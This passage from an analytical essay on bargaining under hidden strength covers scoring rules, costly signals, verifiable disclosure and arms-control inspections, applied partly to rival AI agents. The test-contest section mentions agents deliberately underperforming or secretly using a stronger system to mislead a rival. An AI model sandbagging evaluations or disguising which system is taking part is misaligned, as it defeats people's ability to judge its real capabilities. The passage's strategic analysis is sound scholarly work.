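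| Chance that the fight happens anyway | K needed | Penalty for an honest strong B that loses | Average loss from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16,500 | 10,560 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 960 | 2 |
| 25% | 500 | 320 | 5 |

A strong B that reports honestly still loses one fight in five. If the chance of fighting is 1%, B would owe 10,560 after a loss, in a dispute over 100. A flat fee could refund the average penalty, but B would still need enough money to cover the worst case, and A would have to collect the penalty from an opponent it had just fought. More frequent fights reduce the penalties but waste more. At a 25% chance of fighting, they waste as much as the wars the mediator needs, and the mediator needs no penalties.

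Even a K of 16,500 deters only the jump from 20% to 80%. If B's true chance could be anything and A believed whatever number B gave, each extra percentage point would add 1 to B's share. The gain would rise in proportion to the exaggeration, but the penalty would rise with its square, so B would always benefit from a small one. With a 1% chance of fighting, B would do best to add 30 points. A K ten times as large would cut this to 3 points, but no finite K would cut it to zero.

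A might be able to subtract those 30 points. The penalty makes 30 points B's best exaggeration whatever A subtracts, whereas without a penalty B could respond to a discount by exaggerating more. The method fails near the top of the scale, because every B with a true chance above 70% would say 100%. A would also have to know exactly how much B stood to gain.

### Betting on the fight

A bet seems to offer a simpler test. If B says it has an 80% chance of winning, A can invite it to stake 80 against A's 20 on the outcome. On average, a strong B with an 80% chance would break even, and a weak B with a 20% chance would lose 60.

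The bet has the same problem as the scoring rule. A weak B that accepts the bet and wins a settlement never has to pay, because no fight takes place. If there were a 1% chance of a fight anyway, B would have to stake 7,920 against A's 1,980 before the expected loss outweighed the gain from bluffing.

Bets can also distort the bargaining. If a strong B held an even-money bet of 50 on its own victory, it would expect 30 from the bet in addition to the 70 it expected from fighting, so it would refuse anything less than the whole prize. A would be foolish to accept such a bet without asking why B wanted it, which is the reasoning behind the no-trade theorems.

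Decision markets share this gap. Traders bet on what would happen if somebody made a particular decision, and usually get their money back if nobody does. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) describes earlier research on how to score forecasts that determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If a company drops a new electric car because of a poor sales forecast, it never learns how well the car would have sold. But that research assumed that forecasters don't care which decision is made, and a weak B cares a great deal whether A settles.

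### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Wüthrich and colleagues study forecasters who care what decision their forecasts lead to. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a severe storm is, then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company gains when the city spends more, while one who owns land beside the planned barriers may lose. The city pays the experts based on their forecasts and the weather that follows.

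They prove that if the experts' beliefs affect the decision at all, no finite budget can guarantee that the city makes the decision it would have made had it known those beliefs. For any system of payments, there are some beliefs for which the decision will be wrong by at least

(γ/β) × the decision's sensitivity to the forecasts,

where γ limits the experts' combined stake in the decision and β is the budget. Doubling the budget halves this minimum error but never removes it, just as a larger K reduced B's exaggeration without ending it.

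They also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit for a family of simple decision rules. It concentrates the rewards where a small change in the forecasts would change the decision most. If the city's spending rises steadily with the average forecast, the possible error grows with the square of the slope. Asking more experts reduces this error but gives each one less reason to work hard on a forecast. A cannot spread its reliance across several experts if only B knows B's strength.

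Misreporting is easier to prevent when it comes from bribery than when the forecaster has their own stake. A third party that bribes an expert has to pay for the influence it gains, and a large enough budget for rewarding honest reports can raise the price above what that influence is worth. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a finite budget can stop rational bribery completely. A could use this if a neutral expert knew B's strength and B was trying to bribe that expert.

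In the flood example, the city's decision about what to build doesn't affect whether the storm comes, so the city can always score the experts. Between rivals, the forecaster has a stake, and a settlement also removes the evidence needed to score the forecast. The impossibility result therefore understates how difficult it is to pay B to report honestly.

### Wagers between language models

Payment schemes for AI forecasters now exist, but they address a less adversarial problem. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), Luo, Pennock and Wang combine forecasts from several language models that may have different skills or private information. Each model submits a forecast and a wager, and the size of the wager determines how much the forecast counts.

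After the outcome is known, a model's payment is wager × (score − baseline − c × wager), where c is a constant and the baseline is set by the other models, independently of the model's own forecast. If the score is strictly proper, a model therefore maximizes its expected payment by reporting its forecast honestly, whatever the others do and however much it has wagered. Its best wager is proportional to how far its score is expected to exceed the baseline, and is zero if its score is expected to fall below it.

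Luo and colleagues tested the scheme with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on medical questions, general questions and artificial forecasting problems. In one test, copies of the same model answered medical questions, but only one copy received the relevant research abstract. The combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods in which a central operator can see inside every model.

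The models could not misreport their forecasts in the experiments, because the researchers read each forecast directly from the model's output probabilities and trained only a small added network that chose the wager. The evidence for honest forecasting is therefore the mathematical proof, which assumes that an agent's only goal is to maximise its expected payment and that the outcome of every question becomes known.

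Neither assumption holds for B. A weak B that can gain 60 by changing A's estimate would accept losing a wager in exchange for a successful bluff, and it would lose the wager only if the two sides fought.

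## When does a costly signal make a claim of strength believable?

A weak B loses little by offering a wager that it pays only if the two sides fight. It has more reason to hesitate if it must pay before A responds. Fearon lists five ways states commonly back their claims: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign land, and making public statements that would hurt the leader at home if they proved false. Such an action is a costly signal if its cost or risk would deter a weaker or less resolved side from copying it.

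### What the signal has to cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out how a signal's cost must differ between types of sender. An employer can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones 2. An amount of education y costs a less productive applicant y, in money and effort, and a more productive one y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants go without education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive ones acquire it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the employer then judges every applicant correctly. This works even if education makes nobody more productive, but education must cost more productive applicants less, or everyone would acquire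 the same amount.

For B, the signal must cost a weak type at least as much as it would gain by passing for strong, and a strong type no more than it gains when A believes it. In the running example, those gains are 60 and 10, so the signal has to cost a weak B at least 60 and a strong B at most 10. (The figures for the running example are again simple arithmetic.)

This requirement is much stricter than Spence's. In his model, both groups of applicants gain 1 if the employer thinks they are productive, so any difference in cost makes a credible signal possible. In the dispute, the signal must cost a weak B at least six times as much as it costs a strong B.

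Burning money costs a strong B and a weak B the same, so it can't shift A's belief at all. A strong B would burn money only if it still had at least 70 afterwards, counting what A then gave it. A weak B could burn the same amount and also end up with at least 70, which is far more than it could expect by holding back. All the weak Bs would therefore copy the strong ones, and A would still think B equally likely to be strong or weak.

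### Risking war as a signal

A strong B loses 10 by fighting instead of settling for 80, while a weak B loses 70, so each additional percentage point of war risk reduces their expected payoffs by 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. This seven-to-one ratio is just enough to make the signal believable. A weak B stops gaining from a bluff at the same risk of war as before, 6/7. At that risk, a strong B loses about 8.6 by sending the signal, which is less than the 10 it gains.

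B could create such a risk by starting something it can't fully control, such as sending patrols into a disputed strait. Suppose each patrol has a 10% chance of setting off a war that neither side can stop. After 19 patrols, the total chance of war exceeds 6/7. A strong B is willing to send all 19, while a weak B does better to admit its weakness before sending any.

The signal reduces fighting only slightly. War breaks out in 43% of disputes instead of half, and the average loss from fighting falls from 10 to 8.6, the same results as under a protocol with midway settlements. A strong B ends up with about 71, barely more than it would get from a certain war, and a weak B gets 20 instead of the 50 it received when A couldn't tell the types apart. Before learning its type, B would prefer that no such signal existed, since its average falls from 60 to about 46. In Spence's job market, too, the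 less productive applicants earn less than they would if nobody could signal, and the more productive ones may also be worse off after paying for their education.

Fearon concludes that costly signals will not generally remove the danger of war by miscalculation and may even increase it. He observes that an action which creates a real risk of war easily distinguishes resolved states from others, because resolved states fear war less. A rational state may therefore run that risk deliberately.

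Signals can make war more likely in the milder dispute from earlier, where a strong B wins 55% of the time, a weak B wins 45%, and both accept an even split if there are no signals. Suppose A assumes that any B that runs no risk is weak and offers it 45. A strong B then prefers to take a 50% risk of war, which gives it 50 on average, and a weak B has no reason to copy it. War now breaks out in a quarter of disputes. The strong B gains nothing over the even split, and the weak B loses 5.

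A strong B also needs to share in the gains from peace, or it has no reason to send a costly signal. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gives a B it believes is strong exactly the 70 that B would get by fighting. A weak B gets 10 whether it admits its weakness or fights, so it would bluff unless a claim of strength always led to war. Under those terms, no level of risk both distinguishes a strong B from a weak one and reduces fighting.

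The side that spends the most on signals may not be the most resolved. *Dynamic Screening in International Crises* (Reich 2024) models negotiations in which the most resolved states lose patience and fight, while the least resolved concede early. Moderately resolved states negotiate longest and spend the most on signals. They tend to win concessions because their rival has had more time to concede, even though the rival has not become more convinced of their resolve.

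### Paying now, or paying for backing down

Some signals carry a cost other than the risk of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it makes backing down more damaging, for example when its leader makes a public threat and would lose standing with voters by abandoning it. The economist Thomas Schelling had proposed tying hands in the 1950s, when the United States was looking for ways to make its threats to defend distant interests credible (Reiter 2025, *Introduction*).

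An honest sender would rather tie its hands, because it never incurs the penalty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a signal has to penalize a dishonest sender but need not penalize an honest one. A resolved state can then make the largest pledge available, so a half-hearted pledge suggests weakness. Yoder thinks that pledges that tie a state's hands are widely available in disputes over territory and other assets. A study of a dozen great-power crises by the historian Marc Trachtenberg gives some reason to doubt this, since it found little evidence that leaders' fear of their own public played a crucial role in any of them.

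Whether tied hands help also depends on what B is trying to prove. In the earlier example of hidden resolve, where B's losses from fighting are either 10 or 30, A expects 40 from fighting either type. If B binds itself to fight unless it gets 50, A will concede, because keeping the other 50 is better than the 40 it expects from war. A doesn't need to know how resolute B was beforehand, since the pledge ensures that B will fight if A refuses.

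Such a pledge does much less to make a claim of strength believable, because it doesn't improve B's odds. Suppose B stakes a deposit that it loses if it accepts less than 80. If A refuses, a weak B can give way and lose the deposit, or fight for 10. However large the deposit, a failed bluff leaves a weak B at most 10 worse off than being honest, while a successful bluff leaves it 60 better off. Weak Bs will therefore keep bluffing unless A refuses at least six pledges in seven.

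A would rather keep 20 than fight a B it knows to be strong, so it will refuse only if it suspects that some pledges are false. If the deposit is large enough to make a weak B fight, the two sides are in equilibrium when one weak B in five makes the pledge and A refuses six pledges in seven. War then breaks out in 51% of disputes, slightly more often than if B could not make a pledge.

Sinking costs also works better for signaling resolve than for signaling strength. An irresolute B and a resolute B both gain 10 if A thinks they are resolute. As in the job market, a signal can then separate the two types if the resolute type loses even slightly less by sending it.

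### Four kinds of cost, and demonstrations

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that Fearon's pair is incomplete. A sender can incur a cost at once or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender carries out its threat. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. Quek adds instalment costs, which the sender will incur over time whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can offset by fighting. The table also includes demonstrations of capability, such as a weapons test, which fall outside Quek's scheme. Its last two columns apply the reasoning of the running example.

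| Signal | Example | As evidence of resolve | As evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Building a military base abroad | Good if resolved senders pay even slightly less | Poor unless a weak side pays at least six times as much |
| Instalment cost | Maintaining that base | As above, if the payments will really continue | As above |
| Reducible cost | Evacuating civilians before a war | Good, because fighting becomes cheaper | Poor, because the odds stay the same |
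| Tied hands | Public pledge not to back down | Good, because the sender will now fight | Poor, because the odds stay the same |
| Demonstration | Weapons test or trial contest | Poor, unless it is also expensive or risky | Good, if it resembles the real fight |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he warned Americans to expect months of sacrifice, which is an instalment cost. He also evacuated the families of personnel at the Guantanamo base, which would have made a war less costly. Quek notes that shortly before the Soviet leader Khrushchev proposed a settlement on 26 October, he received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev had also learned that US forces were on a higher level of alert, so it's hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

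Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning, which makes a state more willing to fight. In his model, unlike those with only sunk costs or only tied hands, some states bluff in equilibrium. When B mobilises, A has to revise its estimate because B has become stronger, even if A learns nothing about how strong B was before. In the running example, an arms build-up changes both the 20% and the 80%, and A still has to work out which of the two revised figures applies.

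States seem to prefer spending that would help them in a war to spending that only signals resolve. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a state can usually put the same resources to better use by improving its odds of victory or paying some of the costs of war in advance.

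### Do receivers understand costly signals?

A signal can satisfy the separation condition and still fail if the other side doesn't draw the right conclusion. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this in three experiments. Players who could threaten an opponent were randomly assigned high or low resolve and could attach a sunk cost to the threat. Quek's later paper describes two of the games, one with participants recruited online and one in a laboratory at MIT. The cost was 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Quek set the payoffs so that, in theory, only resolved players would pay it and their opponents would give way.

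Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and resolved senders paid more often. But receivers were about equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats already deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory. Senders expected paying to have more effect than it did.

Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), includes sunk-cost games of this kind and also tests whether private information makes war more likely. In the laboratory games, Quek found no significant effect of private information, but did find one for the commitment problem, in which a side can't be trusted to keep a bargain. The null result counts against Fearon's account, but only for the games the participants played.

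In the 2020 paper, Quek varied the size and kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. They learned that the threat had cost the country 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw only one kind of cost.

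| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat no more credible than a free one, except when the country could recover the cost by fighting. For the other three kinds of cost, credibility ratings fell slightly, which fits the idea that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, but these declines are not statistically significant. A high sunk cost raised the rating by 0.85 points, and a high penalty for backing down raised it by 0.46. The rise for high instalment costs could easily be chance (p = 0.147).

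The four kinds of cost are hard to compare directly because the wording alone evidently had a large effect on ratings. Participants in the first column all read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind except reducible costs. People who read that the country would pay "0" if it did not fulfil its threat, for example, may have taken the mention of a penalty as a sign of commitment.

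Quek's participants in 2020 also judged a dispute between two unnamed countries and had no money at stake. This may explain why high costs swayed them when a smaller cost had not swayed the players in 2016. According to Quek, survey experiments by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) also found that sinking costs and tying hands both improve credibility, and that an elite sample responded much like ordinary citizens.

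Receivers can make the opposite mistake and trust a costly signal that carries no information. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people send promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't say they believed these promises more, so they may have acted for another reason, such as a wish to reward the effort.

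All these experiments concern whether somebody will carry out a threat or keep a promise. To show strength, a sender would also need the receiver to work out why a weaker side could not have sent the same signal.

### What AI agents could put at stake

An AI agent could place money in escrow, where a third party holds it until certain conditions are met. If the deposit is returned after any settlement, it costs a weak agent almost nothing. If the third party destroys the deposit, the agent has only burned money, and if the agent loses it by backing down, it has tied its hands. None of these arrangements makes a claim of strength believable in the running example. Escrow works better when the deposit is itself a source of strength. An agent can't lock up a thousand processors it doesn't have, although a weak agent might rent them for a day. A strong agent that wanted to look weak could deposit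 less.

Software might make binding commitments easier. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in games where each agent proposes its next action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all the agents commit, the environment forces them to do what they proposed. If any declines, they all act freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by betraying the other. In tests on several such dilemmas, the agents earned higher rewards than agents trained with other methods.

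A weak agent can bind itself as easily as a strong one, so the commitment alone is not evidence of strength. But B could use a device like this to send the risky signal described above. It could bind itself to a lottery that starts a fight six times in seven, and neither side could call the lottery off once A believed the claim. The rivals would still fight in 43% of disputes, compared with a quarter under the best protocol that binds both sides. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the game enforced the commitments, but rivals outside a simulation would need somebody to enforce theirs. A strong agent could also hide its strength by declining to commit.

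### Test contests

The result of a contest on agreed tasks can be evidence of strength, so the contest doesn't need to be expensive. Suppose A and B agree on a trial in which B has the same odds as in a real fight, winning 80% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak. One win raises A's belief that B is strong from 50% to 80%. The midway offer is then 68, but a strong B would still rather fight, because fighting is worth 70 to it.

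A best-of-three series of trials is enough to make B's claim of strength believable. A strong B wins the series 89.6% of the time and a weak B 10.4%. After a win, A raises its offer to about 74, which a strong B accepts. War breaks out only when a strong B loses the series, which happens in about 5% of disputes. A weak B is also willing to take part because it might win by luck. Taking part gives it 31 on average, compared with 20 if it admits its weakness.

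The table compares this signal with the others. The last row assumes that each trial is a small armed clash that costs each side 1. The loss includes the costs of the clashes and of any war that follows.

| Signal | War | Average loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 |
| Self-imposed risk of war | 43% | 8.6 |
| Pledge not to back down | 51% | 10.3 |
| Best of three free trials | 5% | 1.0 |
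| Best of three small clashes | 5% | 5.7 |

These results depend on how closely the trial resembles the real fight. If a strong B won each trial 60% of the time and a weak B 40%, the rivals would need a best-of-23 series before a strong B accepted the offer that followed a win. More trials help only if they test abilities that matter in the real fight. A weak agent might train specifically for the agreed tasks, or secretly use a stronger system during the contest. The rivals could make both harder by drawing tasks at random from a wide range shortly before the contest and checking which system is taking part.

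Underperformance is harder to prevent, because an agent that can solve a task can also fail it on purpose. A loss therefore doesn't show that B is weak, although a win does show that B is capable of winning. If B is strong but has reason to feign weakness, as it does when A can prepare for a strong opponent, the contest may only make A more confident in the false belief that B is weak.

A small clash is closer to a real fight than a set of test problems is. Fearon lists limited military engagements among the ways a leader who has no domestic audience to fear can make a claim credible. In the running example, a weak B would also join such a clash, so B's willingness to take part reveals little, and the evidence again comes from the result.

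A weak B could improve its chance of winning the series by putting its best resources into the first few clashes, for example by spending most of its computing budget on them. If this raised its chance of winning each clash from 20% to 50%, a series win would leave A only 64% sure that B was strong. A would offer about 59, and a strong B would fight. A strong B might also hold back its best methods during the clashes to save them for the war. Neither a win nor a loss would then be reliable evidence of B's strength unless the rivals could limit what each side used in the clashes.

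## When will an agent show hard evidence of its strength?

A trial clash gives A only a rough measure of B's strength, and B can distort the result by holding back. B could instead offer evidence that is harder to distort, by letting inspectors count its weapons or opening the records of its past contests to an auditor A trusts. A weak B could refuse to show such evidence but couldn't fake it. Game theorists call this verifiable disclosure. In the simplest case, every B that can prove its strength does so, and A correctly infers that any B that shows nothing is weak.

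### How silence comes to mean weakness

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose B is one of four equally likely types, which win 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, and each can prove its type for free. The prize is still 100 and fighting still costs each side 10, so the midway settlement gives B 80 if A puts B's chances at 80%, 60 if A puts them at 60%, and so on. (The figures for this example and the running example are again simple arithmetic.)

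If every B keeps quiet, A estimates B's chance of winning at the average, 50%, and offers 50. The strongest B would rather fight, which is worth 70 to it, but it can get 80 by showing its evidence. A then knows that a silent B is one of the other three types, so it lowers its offer to 40. That gives the next-strongest type a reason to disclose, and the process continues.

| Types still silent | A's offer to a silent B | Best result for the strongest of them without disclosing | Its result if it discloses |
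|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 50 | 70, by fighting | 80 |
| 60%, 40%, 20% | 40 | 50, by fighting | 60 |
| 40%, 20% | 30 | 30, either way | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 20, by settling | 20 |

In the end only the weakest B stays silent, so its silence tells A how strong it is. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't require actual rounds of disclosure, because both sides can work through the table in advance. A learns B's strength whatever B's type, and the two sides don't fight.

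Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain why the classic argument for full disclosure is so powerful. A can always make concealment unprofitable by assuming the worst about a silent B. And in any group of types that A can't tell apart, at least one would gain by identifying itself, so full disclosure is the only stable outcome. Partial disclosure fails for the same reason. If B proves only that it wins at least 40% of the time, A will infer that B couldn't prove more and treat it as a type that wins exactly 40% of the time.

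### Why an agent might still keep quiet

The argument assumes A knows that B has evidence. Dye (1985) dropped this assumption. Suppose each type has evidence only half the time, and A can't tell whether a silent B is hiding evidence or has none. The 80% and 60% types disclose when they can, but when they have no evidence they join the silent group and raise its average to about 43%. A 40% type that has evidence now does better by hiding it and taking 43.

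The unravelling is therefore incomplete. The 80% and 60% types without evidence both prefer fighting to an offer of 43, so war breaks out in a quarter of disputes. That is no better than if nobody had evidence, because a 60% type could then have accepted an even split. Rival software agents could reduce doubt about who really lacks evidence by agreeing on a test that any agent can run, since an agent that refused could hardly claim to have none.

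Disclosure must also cost less than the agent gains from it. In the table, every type that discloses gains exactly 10, half the total cost of war. If audits and inspections cost B more than 10, even the 80% type would rather fight, and no type discloses.

A must also infer weakness from silence. If it kept offering 50 to every silent B, the 40% and 20% types would stay silent to get the better offer. In the experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, GPT-5-mini assumed the worst about whatever a sender left out, but it also doubted true claims.

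B will show hard evidence of its strength only if it also wants to look strong. A strong B planning a surprise attack would withhold its evidence and be glad if A took its silence for weakness.

### Evidence that weakens the side that shows it

Unravelling also fails if showing the evidence reduces B's strength. In 1904, Japan could not have explained how it planned to beat Russia without making the plan less likely to work.

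In the running example, a strong B wins 80% of the time. If proving its strength lowers that probability by h, B wins with probability 0.8 − h after disclosing, so the midway settlement gives it 80 − 100h. If it stays silent and fights, it gets 70. A strong B therefore discloses only if h is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points.

The same limit holds for any prize V and costs of fighting c and d. By disclosing and settling, B saves the cost of a war and, under the midway rule, receives half the combined saving. It discloses only if

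hV ≤ (c + d)/2,

which means that the loss in its expected prize may be at most half the total cost of war.

Whether B discloses its strength depends heavily on the bargaining rule. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gives a proven strong B only what B could still win by fighting, so B won't disclose if doing so harms it at all. If B received the whole saving from avoiding a fight, it could accept a loss of up to 20 points from disclosure. If the loss is 15 points and the two sides would settle midway, B would get 65, so it fights without disclosing. Both sides would do better if A promised beforehand to give B 72, but once A has seen the evidence, it has no reason to offer more than 65.

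An agent may withhold proof of its strength if providing it would also reveal a vulnerability. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so if it thinks both places are equally likely, it attacks neither. Inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also find the weak point. If the rival thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, a country with a strong army refuses the inspection and the two go to war, even though the country could have proved its strength.

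### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the risk of revealing useful military information has prevented most agreements to limit weapons. In their model, A offers B better terms in return for a promise not to arm, and B can open itself to monitoring. The more A can see, the more likely it is to catch B cheating, but it may also learn things that would help it in a war against B.

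B keeps its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is what B spends trying to arm during one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how much better off B would be if it succeeded than if A caught and punished it. A notices a successful attempt at once and a failed one with probability τ. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, and δ is the weight B puts on the next period. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

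As an invented example, leave δ aside and suppose that an attempt costs 2 and succeeds one time in ten, and that the reward is worth 40. A has to detect at least 39% of failed attempts if success would gain B 200, and 94% if success would gain B 400.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum on how much A can learn before it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection regime works. But if monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

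The gap between the two limits depends on what other secrets are near the thing being inspected. To check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, inspectors need to visit a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, where they would see much else.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings, including Iraq and the period between the world wars. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany was weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered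 only large warships, which states could count through espionage.

Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The exceptions came when the trade-off seemed mild, as in the second round of negotiations over intermediate-range missiles.

Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which may also explain why it kept inspectors out. The naval agreement is stronger evidence than the Iraqi case because the same governments, at the same time, limited the weapons that were easy to count and failed to limit the rest.

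A strong B has an easier task than Iraq in one respect, because it can choose what to show, while a state trying to prove that it has no forbidden weapons has to open every place where they might be. But A may then suspect that B has shown its best forces and hidden its weaknesses.

### Which secrets states reveal

Some military capabilities lose nearly all their value once the rival knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a flaw in the enemy's software is useless once the enemy repairs it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these capabilities clandestine. A rival probably won't believe a state that merely claims it can disable the rival's missiles, but if the state demonstrates the method, the rival can develop a defence.

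States usually keep clandestine military capabilities secret but sometimes reveal them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could develop a substitute and if its rival would struggle to respond. Long explained the reasoning in the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). The table summarises his explanation.

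| | Rival can respond easily | Rival would need a long time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on how long |
| The state has substitutes | Depends on how many | Reveal |

Their main case is the American ability to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, the United States kept this ability secret because it had no equally good source of warning of a Soviet attack and thought the Soviets could easily counter the tracking if they learned of it. A spy ring in the US Navy then revealed it to the Soviets. They developed longer-range missiles and moved their submarines closer to home, where Soviet forces could protect them, and the United States took years to regain part of its tracking ability.

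By the 1980s, American officials believed the Soviets would have great difficulty building quieter submarines, and they openly discussed the recovered ability to track them in Congress. The change fits the theory, but by then the Soviets had already learned about the earlier tracking from their spies, so the Americans also had less to hide.

Two smaller cases fall in opposite corners of the table. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications. It never told the Soviets, apparently because they could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which exposed Soviet lies about the incident. The United States had other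 ways to listen in, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

The table shows why the number of such secrets matters in the running example. If a strong B owed its whole advantage to a single flaw in A's software, revealing it could cut B's chance of winning from 80% to 20%. That 60-point loss is six times what B can accept. If B knew of six flaws, each worth ten points, it could reveal one and break even. Revealing it would help only if A took it as proof that B knew of others.

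A state can sometimes show what a capability does without revealing how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. As of 1988, the CIA had found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. The account of the deception comes partly from one of its chief architects, so it may overstate his success.

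Holmes (2020) similarly argues in *Article Review 145* that the owner of a long-range missile can show that it hits ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical data secret. A display is not hard evidence if a weaker side could also put it on, and Holmes explains how appearances can mislead. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked harmless because their superior missiles were inside the hull.

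In the International Security podcast, Long warns against revealing capabilities in a crisis unless the state can make its political gains permanent. Otherwise, the rival might back down, fix the vulnerabilities it has just learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later.

### When the ability to prove strength hurts

Being able to prove its strength may leave B worse off, even if the proof requires no resources and reveals nothing else. In the running example, such proof ends the wars and raises A's average payoff from 30 to 50, but it lowers B's from 60 to 50 because a weak B can no longer pass as strong. B would therefore oppose disclosure before learning whether it is strong or weak.

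*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which an AI harms the side it serves in this way. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The AI knows the defender's type and can prove it publicly. The table gives both sides' payoffs for each choice the attacker can make.

| Attacker's choice | Payoff to a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against it | Payoff to a weak defender | Attacker's payoff against it |
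|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from doing nothing, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, if the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But if the AI stays silent, the attacker knows the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

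The payoff of −10 makes the effect large, but the AI would still lower the defender's average payoff if a major attack left a weak defender with anything less than 1. This result depends on the attacker knowing that the AI exists and what information it has, so an AI kept secret would not lower the defender's average.

The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. A promise alone is not enough, because the AI does better by breaking it whenever the defender turns out to be strong. Even private advice can hurt the defender. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, an AI helps the defender make a correct guess that the defender would otherwise not have risked. The attacker expects this and changes its own move, so the defender gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

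### Choosing afterwards, or committing beforehand

A sender does not always need to commit to a disclosure rule before learning its type. Ali and colleagues prove that under three conditions, a sender who chooses what to reveal after learning its type can achieve almost exactly the same average payoffs for both sides as under any rule it could have committed to.

The conditions are that no type gains by revealing itself completely, that every possible statement is true of some type that no other type would want to be mistaken for, and that types vary continuously, so that the receiver's beliefs can change slightly without much effect on its best response. The first condition is the opposite of the one that drives unravelling. It holds when A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because A offers a B that has proved it is strong only the 70 it would get by fighting.

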